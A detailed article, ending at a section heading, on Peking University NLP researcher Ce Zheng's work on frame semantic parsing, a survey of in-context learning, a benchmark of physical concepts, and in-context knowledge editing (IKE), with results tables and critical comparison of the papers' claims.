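# Ce Zheng: research on in-context learning and knowledge editing at Peking University

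## Ce Zheng's public record and the early work on frame semantics, 2022 to 2023

Ce Zheng (郑策) is a natural language processing researcher who published from Peking University between 2021 and 2025. Zheng's best-known work is in-context knowledge editing (IKE), a method for changing what a language model answers about a fact. The method, described in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023), adds the new fact and worked examples to the text the model reads and leaves the model itself unchanged. Most of Zheng's earlier papers are about an older problem, frame semantic parsing, which means working out what kind of situation a sentence describes and who or what plays which part in it.

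A language model is a program that, after training on a large body of text, gives a probability to each possible continuation of its input. Its parameters are internal numbers that are set in training and stay fixed in ordinary use. The prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue or answer. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training an existing model further on examples of one task. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers that researchers use to compare systems.

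### The public record

Ce Zheng's author page in the ACL Anthology, an online archive of computational linguistics papers, lists seven papers from 2022 to 2025. Another copy of the page lists an eighth, from 2021, and a ninth appeared at AAAI, a general AI conference. Five of the nine are about frame semantics. The other four are IKE, a survey of in-context learning, a test of what language models know about physical concepts, and Math-Minos, a checker for mathematical reasoning.

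Baobao Chang is a co-author of eight of the nine, usually listed last. Chang is an associate professor in the university's Institute of Computational Linguistics, according to Peking University's *Chang, Baobao* page, and leads a research group, PKUNLP-ICLER. Chang's work with students includes semantic role labeling for Chinese, which is closely related to frame semantic parsing, so Zheng began in an area close to the group's existing work. The frame papers of 2021 and 2022 list Zheng's affiliation as the Key Laboratory of Computational Linguistics at Peking University, while the IKE paper lists the National Key Laboratory for Multimedia Information Processing, in the School of Computer Science.

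Searches in English and Chinese found no personal page for Zheng, and no record of a degree, dates of study, current position or public statement on AI risk. One 2023 paper lists an e-mail address for Zheng on the university's student domain, but IKE, from the same year, lists one on the university's main domain, so the student address is at most weak evidence that Zheng was a student then.

At least two other researchers share the name. One works in computer vision. The other, Ce (Chris) Zheng of Pengcheng Lab, wrote a doctoral thesis on interference in wireless networks and now works on combining large language models with networking. This makes a mix-up easy, especially since Chang listed Peng Cheng Laboratory as a second affiliation in 2021.

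The same few people recur on the papers about language models:

- Lei Li, at Peking University on the IKE paper, is also first author of the test of physical concepts. Two different people named Lei Li signed the survey of in-context learning.
- Qingxiu Dong, also at Peking University, is first author of that survey.
- Zhiyong Wu, a co-author of IKE and the survey, was at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory when IKE came out.
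- Jingjing Xu was at the same Shanghai laboratory, though with a Peking University e-mail address.

On frame semantics Zheng's most frequent partner besides Chang was Xudong Chen, also of Peking University.

### What a frame parser does

Frame semantics, which goes back to the linguist Charles Fillmore in the 1970s, holds that people understand a word by relating it to background knowledge of a typical situation, called a frame. FrameNet, a database that Fillmore and others built at Berkeley, catalogs these frames. Its Attack frame, for instance, has roles for an Assailant who physically attacks a Victim, perhaps with a Weapon, at some Place and for some Purpose. Version 1.5 has 1,019 frames and 9,634 roles, and version 1.7 has 1,221 frames.

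Chen, Zheng and Chang (2021), in *Joint Multi-Decoder Framework with Hierarchical Pointer Network for Frame Semantic Parsing*, explain the task with a sentence about a bank form. It contains the verb "write" and the phrases "I", "my name" and "on the deposit slip". A parser goes through three steps:

1. It identifies the frame. Here "write" evokes Text_creation.
2. It finds the arguments, meaning the phrases that fill in the frame, and marks where each begins and ends.
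3. It labels their roles. "I" is the Author, "my name" is the Text, and "on the deposit slip" is the Form.

Picking the frame looks easy for "write" but is harder for many other words. "Get" can evoke Getting, Arriving or Board_vehicle, and only the context shows that "Can he just get on a plane and fly to Paris?" is about boarding. Each frame has its own roles, so choosing the wrong frame causes errors in the steps that follow.

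The usual score for a whole parse is F1, which equals 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of the system's answers that are right and recall *R* is the share of the right answers that the system finds. F1 is given here on a scale of 0 to 100. A phrase has to match exactly at both ends to count as right.

Many earlier systems ran the three steps separately or let them interact very little. Chen and colleagues made finding and labeling alternate, so that identifying "I" as the Author helps the system find "my name" as the Text. The system scored 76.0 on FrameNet 1.5, against 75.3 for the previous best. When they cut the links between the steps, the score fell back to 75.3, which is decent evidence that the links were responsible for the gain. Using BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, to encode the sentence helped much more, raising the score to 80.2.

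### KID: knowledge as a graph

The 2021 system learned about each frame and role only from labeled sentences. FrameNet also records how frames relate to one another and what each role means. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) set out to use that knowledge in *A Double-Graph Based Framework for Frame Semantic Parsing*. Their parser, KID ("Knowledge-guided Incremental semantic parser with Double-graph"), has two graphs.

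The frame knowledge graph is the same for every sentence. Its nodes are frames and roles, and its three kinds of links are based on FrameNet. Some join related frames. For example, Receiving inherits from Getting because receiving something is a way of getting it. Others map the roles of one frame to the matching roles of a related frame. The rest join roles within a frame based on their definitions, as when the definition of Assailant mentions the Victim. KID uses this graph to compute a vector, a list of numbers, for each frame and role, so the vector for a rare frame can include information from its better-documented neighbors.

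KID builds a separate frame semantic graph for each sentence as it parses. The graph starts with the target word and its frame. At each step, KID adds one argument, linked to the target by its role, and uses the graph so far to help choose the next argument. For the bank sentence, the graph would start with "write" and Text_creation, then add "I", "my name" and "on the deposit slip" in turn. This process continues the alternation of the 2021 system in a more explicit form.

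KID improved on the previous best by up to 1.7 F1 points across two versions of FrameNet. On FrameNet 1.5, it scored 77.7 against 76.0 for the 2021 system, beating a record that Zheng had helped to set.

That October Zheng was also second author of a parser paper in Chinese, *Knowledge-integrated Joint Model For Multi-target Frame Semantic Parsing* (Chen, Zheng and Chang, 2022). The researchers noted that most sentences in the FrameNet training data contain several frame-evoking words, while existing parsers handled one at a time. Their model handles them together. It roughly predicts the arguments, uses that prediction to help choose the frame, and then uses the frame to find the arguments properly. It scored 78.5 on FrameNet 1.5, and 76.6 without its graph of frame relations. The BERT version of the 2021 system scored 76.4 with the same training data.

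FrameNet also has about 150,000 exemplar sentences, each with labels for a single target word. Training on them had raised earlier parsers' scores by three to four points, but it raised the multi-target model's score by less than one. Chen and colleagues suspected that sentences with one labeled word were a poor fit for a model designed to handle several. This is why the older system, which did train on exemplars, still had the higher score, at 80.2.

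### AGED: definitions as queries

Zheng's next first-author paper dropped the graph and used FrameNet's definitions as plain text. *Query Your Model with Definitions in FrameNet* (Zheng, Wang and Chang, 2022) took the frame as given and addressed only finding and labeling arguments. Its system, AGED, appends the frame's definition to the sentence and runs the combined text through BERT. Each role name in the definition then serves as a query. For example, the system uses the vector for "Victim" to compute which words in the sentence most likely begin and end the Victim phrase. It selects a dummy position at the start of the input when it finds no such phrase.

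One definition covers all the roles of a frame, so a single pass is enough. Zheng and colleagues compared this with asking a separate question for each role, such as what the Assailant of Attack is. The questions needed 44,252 passes over the test data instead of 4,458, and scored slightly lower, 73.69 against 74.28. In the main comparison AGED scored 76.91 on FrameNet 1.7, where KID had 75.6. (Both figures are for arguments and roles only, so they don't line up with KID's 77.7.)

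To test AGED on unseen frames, Zheng and colleagues removed every training example of three frames, including Getting and Arriving. AGED's score on those frames fell from 86.26 to 82.45, while KID's had fallen from 70.32 to 56.26 in the same experiment. The two systems' scores are not comparable because KID ran without a pretrained language model in this experiment, which may also explain some of the difference in the drops. A separate test gives clearer evidence that AGED can handle unseen frames. After training on FrameNet 1.5, it scored 72.86 on frames that exist only in version 1.7, not far below the 74.73 it reached on the whole version 1.7 test after training on that version.

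So a description in the input could replace most of the missing training examples. IKE later also put new information in the text rather than in the parameters, but it involved no training of the model. Zheng and colleagues had trained AGED on thousands of labeled sentences specifically to read FrameNet definitions.

### CoFFTEA: choosing among a thousand frames

AGED did not address how to choose the frame. Most systems made this easier with lexicon filtering, which looks the word up in FrameNet and considers only the frames listed for it. For "get", that leaves a handful of candidates. But no hand-made word list is complete, and a word missing from the list has no candidate frames.

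In *Coarse-to-Fine Dual Encoders are Better Frame Identification Learners*, An, Zheng and colleagues (2023) wanted a system that works with or without the filter. The paper marks Zheng as an equal contributor. Their system, CoFFTEA, has two encoders, both starting from BERT. The target encoder turns the word in its sentence into a vector *t*, and the frame encoder turns a frame's name and definition into a vector *f*. The system picks the frame whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to *t*, meaning it points most nearly in the same direction. It can compute the frame vectors once and store them, so searching all 1,221 frames takes little computation.

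Training both encoders against every frame at every step would cost too much. Earlier systems with two encoders therefore froze the frame encoder. CoFFTEA keeps it trainable by comparing the right frame *f*⁺ with only a small set *N* of wrong ones, a method known as contrastive learning. The quantity to minimize is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(t, f^{+})/\tau)}{\sum_{f \in N \cup \{f^{+}\}} \exp(\cos(t, f)/\tau)}$$

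where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates similar scores. The loss shrinks as *t* moves toward the right frame and away from the wrong ones.

The choice of *N* affects what the system learns. In coarse training, the wrong frames are the right answers for other sentences in the same batch, and most are unrelated to the target word. In fine training, they are the other frames that the same word can evoke, topped up to 15 with "sibling" frames that inherit from the same parent and, if needed, random frames. CoFFTEA does coarse training on the exemplar sentences, then fine training on the standard training set.

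An and colleagues report accuracy with the filter, R@1 without it (how often the right frame ranks first among all frames), and an overall score, the harmonic mean of the two. The strongest earlier system with both figures was KGFI, which Xuefeng Su and colleagues published in 2021. On FrameNet 1.7 the results were:

| System | Trained on exemplars | Accuracy with filter | R@1 without filter | Overall |
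|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGFI | no | 92.40 | 85.81 | 88.98 |
| Coarse training only | no | 91.58 | 84.88 | 88.10 |
| Coarse training only | yes | 91.36 | 87.38 | 89.33 |
| Fine training only | no | 92.70 | 78.33 | 84.91 |
| CoFFTEA | yes | 92.64 | 87.34 | 89.91 |

CoFFTEA beats KGFI by 0.93 points overall and by 1.53 in R@1. The results support using both kinds of training, since fine training alone does badly on the full list of frames and coarse training alone is weaker among close candidates. It is less clear that the method itself is better than KGFI, which was not trained on the exemplars. Without them, coarse training gives a lower R@1 than KGFI, so the extra data may account for the whole 1.53 points. An and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not directly comparable. They also point out that exemplars do not always help, since an earlier system by Fabio Tamburini lost 0.91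 points of accuracy when it was trained on them.

They then hid the target word to see how much the system relied on context. CoFFTEA's accuracy fell by 6.82 points, about half the drop of the closest baseline. This suggests that CoFFTEA may be able to handle words missing from FrameNet's list, but the evidence is indirect because FrameNet has no test set of such words.

### Frame semantics after large language models

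Research on frames has since moved to much larger models. *Can LLMs Extract Frame-Semantic Arguments?* (2025) covers models with up to 78 billion parameters, and uses the roles a model predicts under each candidate frame to decide which frame fits. In *FrameBench*, Yano and Sasano (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions in English and Japanese about which frame a verb evokes in different contexts. Small models struggled, but several large ones beat the human reference scores.

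Specialized training may not be necessary either. In *Exploring In-Context Learning for Frame-Semantic Parsing*, Garat, Moncecchi and Wonsever (2025) used in-context learning, which means getting a model to do a task by putting examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. They gave six large language models FrameNet's definitions and some labeled sentences, and reached an F1 of 94.3 for frames and 77.4 for roles. These scores can't be compared with those of KID or CoFFTEA because they tested only frames for violent events.

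## The survey of in-context learning and a test of physical concepts, 2023 to 2024

While still publishing on frames, Zheng helped write *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2022), a review of the technique behind IKE. The first version went online on 31 December 2022, and its writers knew of no earlier review of the subject. They revised it several times before it appeared at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, in November 2024.

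Zheng is the fourth author. According to an appendix, Qingxiu Dong led the project, and Dong, Lei Li, Damai Dai and Zheng discussed and wrote the initial draft and the update that became the second version. Other co-authors wrote the third and fourth versions, and Zheng is not listed as a contributor to those.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Dong and colleagues base their definition on the 2020 paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3: in-context learning lets a language model learn a task from a few demonstrations. A demonstration is one worked example, an input together with its answer. Let *x* be the new input, called the query, and *Y* the set of candidate answers *y*₁ to *y*ₘ. The demonstration set *C* contains *k* demonstrations and, optionally, an instruction that describes the task. A scoring function *f* uses the model *M* to score each candidate, and the candidate with the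 highest score is the prediction *ŷ*:

$$P(y_j \mid x) \triangleq f_{M}(y_j, C, x), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_j \in Y} P(y_j \mid x)$$

Suppose the task is to label restaurant reviews. The prompt contains "The soup was cold: Negative" and "A wonderful evening: Positive", and ends with the query "I would happily go back:". If the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.6 as the next word and "Negative" 0.1, the prediction is Positive. The other 0.3 belongs to words that are not candidate labels and is ignored.

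Fine-tuning on the same two reviews would affect the model's answers to every later prompt, while in-context learning affects only the answers to prompts that contain the examples. In-context learning also works on models that users can reach only through a company's service. But the model has to process the examples along with the query, which takes more computation as their number grows, and they have to fit within its maximum input length. Adding more examples doesn't always improve accuracy and can lower it.

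The restaurant example uses the simplest scoring function, the probability of the answer. A second method picks the candidate with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable the whole text is under the model. A third works backward, scoring each label by the probability of the review given that label. In Dong and colleagues' tests, perplexity took 2.6 times as long as the simple method and the backward method 2.9 times. They rate the backward method as the most stable when the examples change, but its performance varied the most in their own measurements. Its variance over five random draws of examples was 3.03, compared with 0.93 for the simple method and 0.78 for perplexity.

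### Which examples, and in what order

A common way to choose demonstrations is to take the labeled examples most similar to the query, by comparing vectors that represent their meaning. Some researchers instead train a separate program to find useful examples. The 2024 version of the survey includes a comparison of three methods that need no such training:

- "topk" takes the examples most similar to the query.
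- "votek" looks for a diverse and representative set.
- "mdl" starts from similar examples and picks the combination and order that would let the model encode the answer in the fewest bits, which roughly means the ones that leave it least uncertain.

Each prompt had eight demonstrations. The scores are average percent accuracies over five datasets covering sentiment, commonsense questions, news topics and whether one sentence follows from another.

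| Model | topk | votek | mdl |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.5 | 34.9 | 54.4 |
| GPT-J | 63.9 | 50.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama3 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 70.9 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the model, since mdl scores highest on GPT-2 and topk on the other three. But topk leads mdl by at most 0.6 points on those three, with no margin of error given, so it seems fairer to call the two methods tied there. The choice of method mattered much less for the newer models. The gap between the best and worst methods was 19.5 points on GPT-2 and 13.3 on GPT-J, but only 2.4 on Qwen2 and 1.0 on Llama3. Size alone can't explain this, because GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and Qwen2 has 7 billion. The two newer models had been trained to follow instructions, which may be part of the reason.

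Llama3 came out in 2024, so this experiment can't have been in the two versions that Zheng helped write.

The format of the prompt also matters. Pairing an input with its answer is often enough, but the answer to a math word problem doesn't show how to reach it. Chain-of-thought prompting helps with such tasks by adding the intermediate steps to each demonstration. A written instruction can help too. Language models can generate instructions and demonstrations, which saves human effort.

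Yao Lu and colleagues had found that many kinds of model are also sensitive to the order of the demonstrations, and eight demonstrations can be ordered in 40,320 ways. One remedy is to put the demonstration most similar to the query right before it. Another is to order the demonstrations from simple to complex.

Researchers disagreed about whether the answers in the demonstrations have to be right. Sewon Min and colleagues had found that pairing inputs with correct labels mattered little, and that the format and the range of possible labels mattered more. Later studies found that correct pairing does matter. Jerry Wei and colleagues showed that large models can learn flipped labels, such as "negative" for good reviews. This result is the most relevant to IKE, which works only if a model follows its prompt over what it learned in training.

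### Updating facts through the prompt

A 2023 version of the survey has a passage on using demonstrations to correct outdated or false knowledge. In an early trial by Chenglei Si and colleagues, GPT-3 changed its answer 85% of the time when the prompt contained examples that contradicted what it had learned, and larger models did better. Dong and colleagues warned that such demonstrations might also disturb correct knowledge, but they cited IKE as evidence that well-designed ones could match methods that change the model's parameters, with far fewer side effects.

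The 2024 passage is shorter, no longer cites IKE, and makes the stronger claim that demonstrations have higher success rates than methods that change the parameters. The earlier wording is closer to IKE's abstract, which calls the success rate "competitive".

### Why it works

Dong and colleagues discussed several explanations of in-context learning. One is that the examples help the model infer a concept the examples share. Another concerns attention heads, units that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had identified "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it.

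They found gradient descent the most promising explanation. This is the procedure that changes parameters in small steps during training to reduce the model's errors. Damai Dai, a co-author of the survey, had shown with other colleagues that the mathematics of attention can take a similar form, as if each demonstration made a small temporary change to the parameters. The 2024 version adds some doubts, since much of the evidence came from simplified regression problems, and one group argued that transformers, the type of network behind these language models, solve such problems by a different kind of optimization.

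Later experiments have weakened the case for both induction heads and gradient descent. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose output is a compact representation of the task. They disabled each kind in 12 models. Disabling function vector heads sharply reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, as long as the main function vector heads were left on. Yin and Steinhardt list the survey among works that treat induction heads as the key mechanism, which is a little unfair, since the survey presented induction heads as one explanation among several.

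The evidence against gradient descent comes from Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They gave three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for bad ones, and traced how the answer came about:

1. Heads in the middle layers store the type of each sentence at the position of the label that follows it.
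2. When the model reaches the query, heads in later layers compare its type with the stored ones.
3. Those heads copy the labels that match.

The model looks the answer up, and Gao and Gao found no step that resembled gradient descent. They checked the steps by swapping internal signals between nearly identical prompts. This is stronger evidence than a mathematical resemblance, but it covers only simple sentence labeling. Cho, Kato and colleagues had described a similar lookup in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024), which covered models of up to 70 billion parameters and found other mechanisms that work in parallel. More than one mechanism may well be involved. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes an induction head and a separate circuit that pools the examples into a representation of the task.

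Gao and Gao also tested the effect of order by rearranging twelve demonstrations. This made no difference on average, but on half of the prompts it changed the odds between the two labels by a factor of more than 2.7. The result fits the survey's warning about order, at least for individual prompts.

### What text teaches about the physical world

Zheng was also fourth author of a study of what language models know about everyday objects. In *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called VEC, for Visual and Embodied Concepts. Visual concepts are properties that people can see, such as color, while embodied concepts, such as weight, take more than sight to learn. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in the study, so its 2023 scores don't show what current models know.

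VEC has 4,090 items, each with two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The main text-only models were the OPT family, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Li and colleagues turned each item into a true and a false sentence and counted OPT as correct if the true one had the lower perplexity. In one example, OPT was wrong because "The water is colder than the frying oil" had a perplexity of 87.22 and the same sentence with "hotter" had 69.19. Each score is an average over at least four phrasings. BLIP, in the last column, is a much smaller model trained on images as well as text.

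| Concept | Example | OPT, 125 million | OPT, 175 billion | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Is a melon green or black? | 70.0 | 83.1 | 82.6 |
| Shape | Is a lemon round or a triangle? | 57.3 | 65.7 | 84.9 |
| Material | Is a guitar wood or glass? | 82.4 | 85.5 | 80.7 |
| Size | Is an ant larger than a bird? | 46.0 | 59.2 | 76.0 |
| Height | Is a bottle shorter than a truck? | 56.8 | 55.8 | 69.8 |
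| Mass | Is a wooden spoon heavier than a toaster? | 50.0 | 50.2 | 83.9 |
| Temperature | Is ice colder than water? | 54.5 | 59.8 | 75.0 |
| Hardness | Is a pearl softer than glass? | 46.2 | 57.3 | 56.9 |

The largest OPT model scored 85% on material but was at chance on mass. Li and colleagues suggest this is because text often mentions the color and material of things, as in "red apples". Scale helped with color and size, but having 1,400 times as many parameters made no difference on mass. On material, the smallest OPT model already scored 82%. The embodied results are based on few objects, though, and all 654 mass items, for example, come from pairs of 56 objects.

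They also tried in-context learning. With 16 demonstrations in the prompt, the largest OPT model did better on embodied concepts, but its average stayed below that of CLIP, another small model trained on images and captions, which had no demonstrations. Demonstrations can show a model what the task is, but these did not make up for what it hadn't learned about weight or hardness.

To check whether images made the difference, Li and colleagues trained three small models from scratch on the same captions. The one that also learned from the pictures averaged 64.8% on embodied concepts, against 52.6% and 50.4% for the two text-only models. This comparison is better evidence than the one with OPT because all three models had the same training text, but the scoring may have favored the model with pictures. Li and colleagues tested CLIP by comparing an object with a phrase such as "a photo of a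 heavy object", and reported the score for the adjective that worked best. One version of CLIP scored 65% on mass with "heavy" and only 36% with "light-weight".

The paper's abstract describes the vision models' grasp of embodied concepts as "human-level", but its comparison with three volunteers doesn't support that. The best CLIP model scored 18.5 points lower than the volunteers on those tasks.

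Finally, Li and colleagues tried to transfer what CLIP had learned through distillation, training a small text-only model to imitate CLIP's internal representations. The small model's embodied average rose by 3.38 points, from 52.61 to 55.99. They call this comparable to the 4.46 points that OPT gained from a 134-fold increase in size, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. However, the two gains started from different models, and the distilled model was still only six points above chance. Distilling from a smaller CLIP model added only 0.35 points.

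## Editing facts through the prompt: the IKE paper of 2023

A language model trained before an election will keep naming the old president afterward, and retraining it is expensive. Knowledge editing changes a model's answers about a chosen fact while leaving its other answers alone. In May 2023, Zheng and colleagues posted a paper introducing IKE, which does this through in-context learning. The paper appeared at EMNLP that December.

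### What an edit has to achieve

The paper writes a new fact as a pair (*x*∗, *y*∗). The prompt *x*∗ asks for the fact, as in "The president of the US is", and *y*∗ is the answer the model should now give, "Joe Biden". The new answer should also come up when someone rewords the question, while a question about the president of Russia should get the same answer as before. If *D* is the set of prompts that the edit should affect, *f* the new fact and *C* the demonstrations in the prompt, IKE has two goals:

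$$x \in D:\ \text{maximize } P(y^{*} \mid x, f, C) \qquad\quad x \notin D:\ \text{keep } P(y \mid x, f, C) \text{ close to } P(y \mid x)$$

The main test set is CounterFact, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It has 21,919 false facts to write into a model. They are false so that the model is unlikely to believe them already. One record changes the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. CounterFact has three measures:

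- Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one on the exact question edited, here "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is".
- Generalization is the same share for reworded questions, such as "Danielle Darrieux, a native".
- Specificity covers neighboring questions, which are about other subjects with the same old answer, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". It is how often the old answer, French, stays ahead of the new one.

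Each measure also has a margin, the average gap between the two probabilities in percentage points.

Generalization here covers only rewording. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it more broadly, also including questions whose answers logically depend on the edited fact.

### Earlier ways to edit

Zheng and colleagues compared IKE with three methods that change parameters.

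The simplest way to change a fact in a model is to fine-tune it on text that states the new fact. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* that training on a single example tends to overfit, so the model can fail on rewordings and change its answers to unrelated questions.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed MEND, which uses small helper networks to turn the parameter change from fine-tuning into a more targeted one. The networks learn to do this from example edits, with a penalty for changing unrelated answers.

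ROME, from Meng and colleagues, treats one middle layer of the model as a store of facts, where the pattern for a subject such as the Space Needle retrieves the facts about it. To change the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris, ROME computes an entry that leads to the new answer and writes it into that layer's parameters, disturbing other entries as little as possible.

Editing by prompt was not entirely new either. In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) took about 28,000 questions that GPT-3 had answered correctly from memory. Before each question, they put a passage in which another name replaced the right answer, along with 16 demonstrations of answering from such passages. In this trial, which the survey cites, GPT-3 switched to the new answer about 85% of the time. On the larger of the two question sets, it kept the old answer in 4.5% of cases and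 gave a third answer in 10.2%. Si and colleagues did not check whether the passages also changed answers to unrelated questions.

Zheng and colleagues credit that trial as the first of its kind and describe their own paper as, to the best of their knowledge, the first systematic study. They don't cite a closer forerunner, an appendix to *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) that describes a test on CounterFact itself. The prompt gave GPT-3 the new fact, an instruction to leave unrelated facts alone, and examples of questions where the new fact does and doesn't apply. GPT-3 scored 65 on generalization and 75 on specificity. This method contained most of the idea behind IKE, but the test was a side experiment on 34 facts. Zheng and colleagues' claim to the first systematic study seems fair, since they tested 2,000 facts and measured what each ingredient of the prompt contributes.

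### How IKE builds a prompt

IKE needs a library of edits with known right answers. Zheng and colleagues used the first 2,000 CounterFact records as the test set and the other 19,919 as the library. For each new fact, IKE works as follows:

1. A small sentence encoder turns the new fact, together with its old and new answers, into a vector. It does the same for every record in the library.
2. IKE picks the 32 records whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to that of the new fact.
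3. Each record becomes one demonstration, in the template "New Fact: *f*. Prompt: *x* *y*", where *x* is a question or unfinished sentence and *y* its right answer.
4. The demonstrations go into the prompt with the most similar ones last, closest to the question.
5. The new fact and the user's question follow in the same template, and the model fills in the answer.

The demonstrations are of three types, copy, update and retain, in the ratio 1:3:4, so a set of 32 has 4 copy, 12 update and 16 retain demonstrations. IKE spreads the types as evenly as possible through the prompt. The paper illustrates each type with the same "New Fact", that the composer Sylvano Bussotti plays jazz. The old answer was opera.

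| Type | Text after "Prompt:" | Answer | Lesson for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | What does Sylvano Bussotti play? They play | jazz | Repeat the new fact |
| Update | Sylvano Bussotti performs | jazz | Apply it to rewordings |
| Retain | The genre played by Fritz Kreisler is | violin | Ignore it elsewhere |

("Violin" looks like a slip. It isn't a genre, and neighboring questions in CounterFact share the old answer, which would be opera.)

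So half of the demonstrations show the model when *not* to use the new fact.

### Results on CounterFact

Most of the tests used GPT-J, but Zheng and colleagues also ran IKE on the largest OPT model. "New fact alone" means a prompt that contains the new fact but no demonstrations.

| Model and method | Overall | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Specificity margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
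| GPT-J, unedited | 22.0 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 | 7.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 28.7 | 99.9 | 96.4 | 11.9 | −48.6 |
| MEND | 63.6 | 90.4 | 53.4 | 57.6 | −3.3 |
| ROME | 91.5 | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 | 5.0 |
| New fact alone | 63.3 | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 | −2.8 |
| IKE | 89.6 | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 | 35.2 |
| OPT, unedited | 18.7 | 12.6 | 14.3 | 86.9 | 8.4 |
| New fact alone | 58.1 | 99.6 | 94.1 | 32.3 | −7.8 |
| IKE | 94.1 | 100 | 98.8 | 85.1 | 45.5 |

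The overall score is the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and specificity. For IKE on GPT-J it is

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{95.2}+\frac{1}{77.0}} = \frac{3}{0.01000+0.01050+0.01299} \approx 89.6$$

A single very low score lowers the harmonic mean much more than it lowers an ordinary average. With an ordinary average, IKE's score would hardly change, at 90.7, but fine-tuning's would rise from 28.7 to 69.4, hiding that fine-tuning spoils most of the neighboring answers.

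ROME is 1.9 points ahead of IKE on GPT-J, so the abstract's "competitive" is about right. IKE's improvement over prompting with the new fact alone is more impressive. Stating the fact almost always changes the answer, but the model then also prefers the new answer on about 62% of neighboring questions. For example, after reading that Darrieux's native language is English, it might decide that Montesquieu's is too. The demonstrations mostly fix this. They also matter more on the larger model, where the new fact alone did slightly worse than on GPT-J and IKE did better.

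The paper's introduction says that IKE gains 30 points over ROME in specificity. That figure refers to the margin, which is 35.2 for IKE and 5.0 for ROME. ROME is slightly better on the share of neighboring questions where the old answer stays ahead, 78.5 against 77.0. It also isn't clear that a bigger margin is better. The paper's stated goal was to keep probabilities on neighboring questions close to what they had been, and GPT-J's margin was 7.4 before any edit, so ROME comes much closer to that goal. IKE's margin is probably large because 16 of its demonstrations show the model how to answer neighboring questions, while ROME had no such demonstrations.

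The other claim is a 10-point gain over MEND in efficacy. Zheng and colleagues got 90.4 for MEND when they reran it with a slightly different prompt format. Meng and colleagues had reported 97.4 on the same model, and the gain over that score would be less than three points.

The paper also says that ROME requires too much computation to use on a model as large as OPT. Individual edits can't be the whole problem, because *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that ROME takes about four seconds per edit on GPT-J. But IKE has to process its 32 demonstrations again with every question. Its clearer advantage is that it doesn't need access to the model's parameters.

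Larger models generally did better with IKE. Across five models from 1.5 billion to 175 billion parameters, generalization rose from 85.1 to 98.8 and specificity from 72.0 to 85.1, though not with every increase in size. The smallest model had room for only 16 demonstrations. The December version of the paper adds three then-new models of about 7 billion parameters. Specificity was 74.1 for LLaMA, 82.6 for Vicuna and 83.7 for the chat version of LLaMA-2. Vicuna's generalization was 88.9, lower than GPT-J's.

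### Which demonstrations matter

Zheng and colleagues then changed one thing about the prompt at a time, again on GPT-J. Efficacy stayed at 99.6 or higher throughout.

| Prompt | Overall | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IKE, 32 demonstrations | 89.6 | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| 16 demonstrations | 87.0 | 91.7 | 73.6 |
| 4 demonstrations | 81.5 | 83.5 | 67.5 |
| Randomly chosen demonstrations | 70.3 | 95.8 | 45.0 |
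| Random order | 88.9 | 95.4 | 75.1 |
| No copy demonstrations | 88.6 | 96.9 | 73.9 |
| No update demonstrations | 84.4 | 73.8 | 83.4 |
| No retain demonstrations | 28.0 | 99.8 | 11.5 |

The retain demonstrations matter most. Without them, specificity falls to 11.5, far below the 37.9 that GPT-J reached with no demonstrations. If the new fact supplies the answer in every example, the model apparently learns to use it every time. Without the update demonstrations, the model answers fewer reworded questions correctly but more neighboring ones. The mix of types therefore trades generalization against specificity. Zheng and colleagues chose the 1:3:4 ratio in light of these results. They don't mention a separate set of records for tuning it, so the ratio may be slightly overfit to the 2,000 test records.

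The order of the demonstrations made little difference on average, despite the warning in the survey. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because all the demonstrations are closely related to the new fact.

Choosing similar records matters much more, since random ones reduce specificity to 45.0. IKE therefore depends on a large library of suitable examples. In CounterFact the library and the test questions also have the same format, which helps IKE and is less likely in practice. To see how much this helped, Zheng and colleagues replaced the short new facts in 100 cases with longer Wikipedia passages edited to contain the new answer. IKE scored 75 on questions whose answers should change and 73 on those whose answers shouldn't, against 65 and 64 for the passage alone. The demonstrations added about ten points to each score, compared with the 39 points of specificity they had added in the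 main test.

IKE can also affect longer answers. After an edit that made Manila the twin city of Lyon, GPT-J wrote that people in Lyon's twin city speak the language of the Philippines. This is encouraging because the new fact doesn't mention language, but the paper prints only five such examples.

### Side effects, and what counts as forgetting

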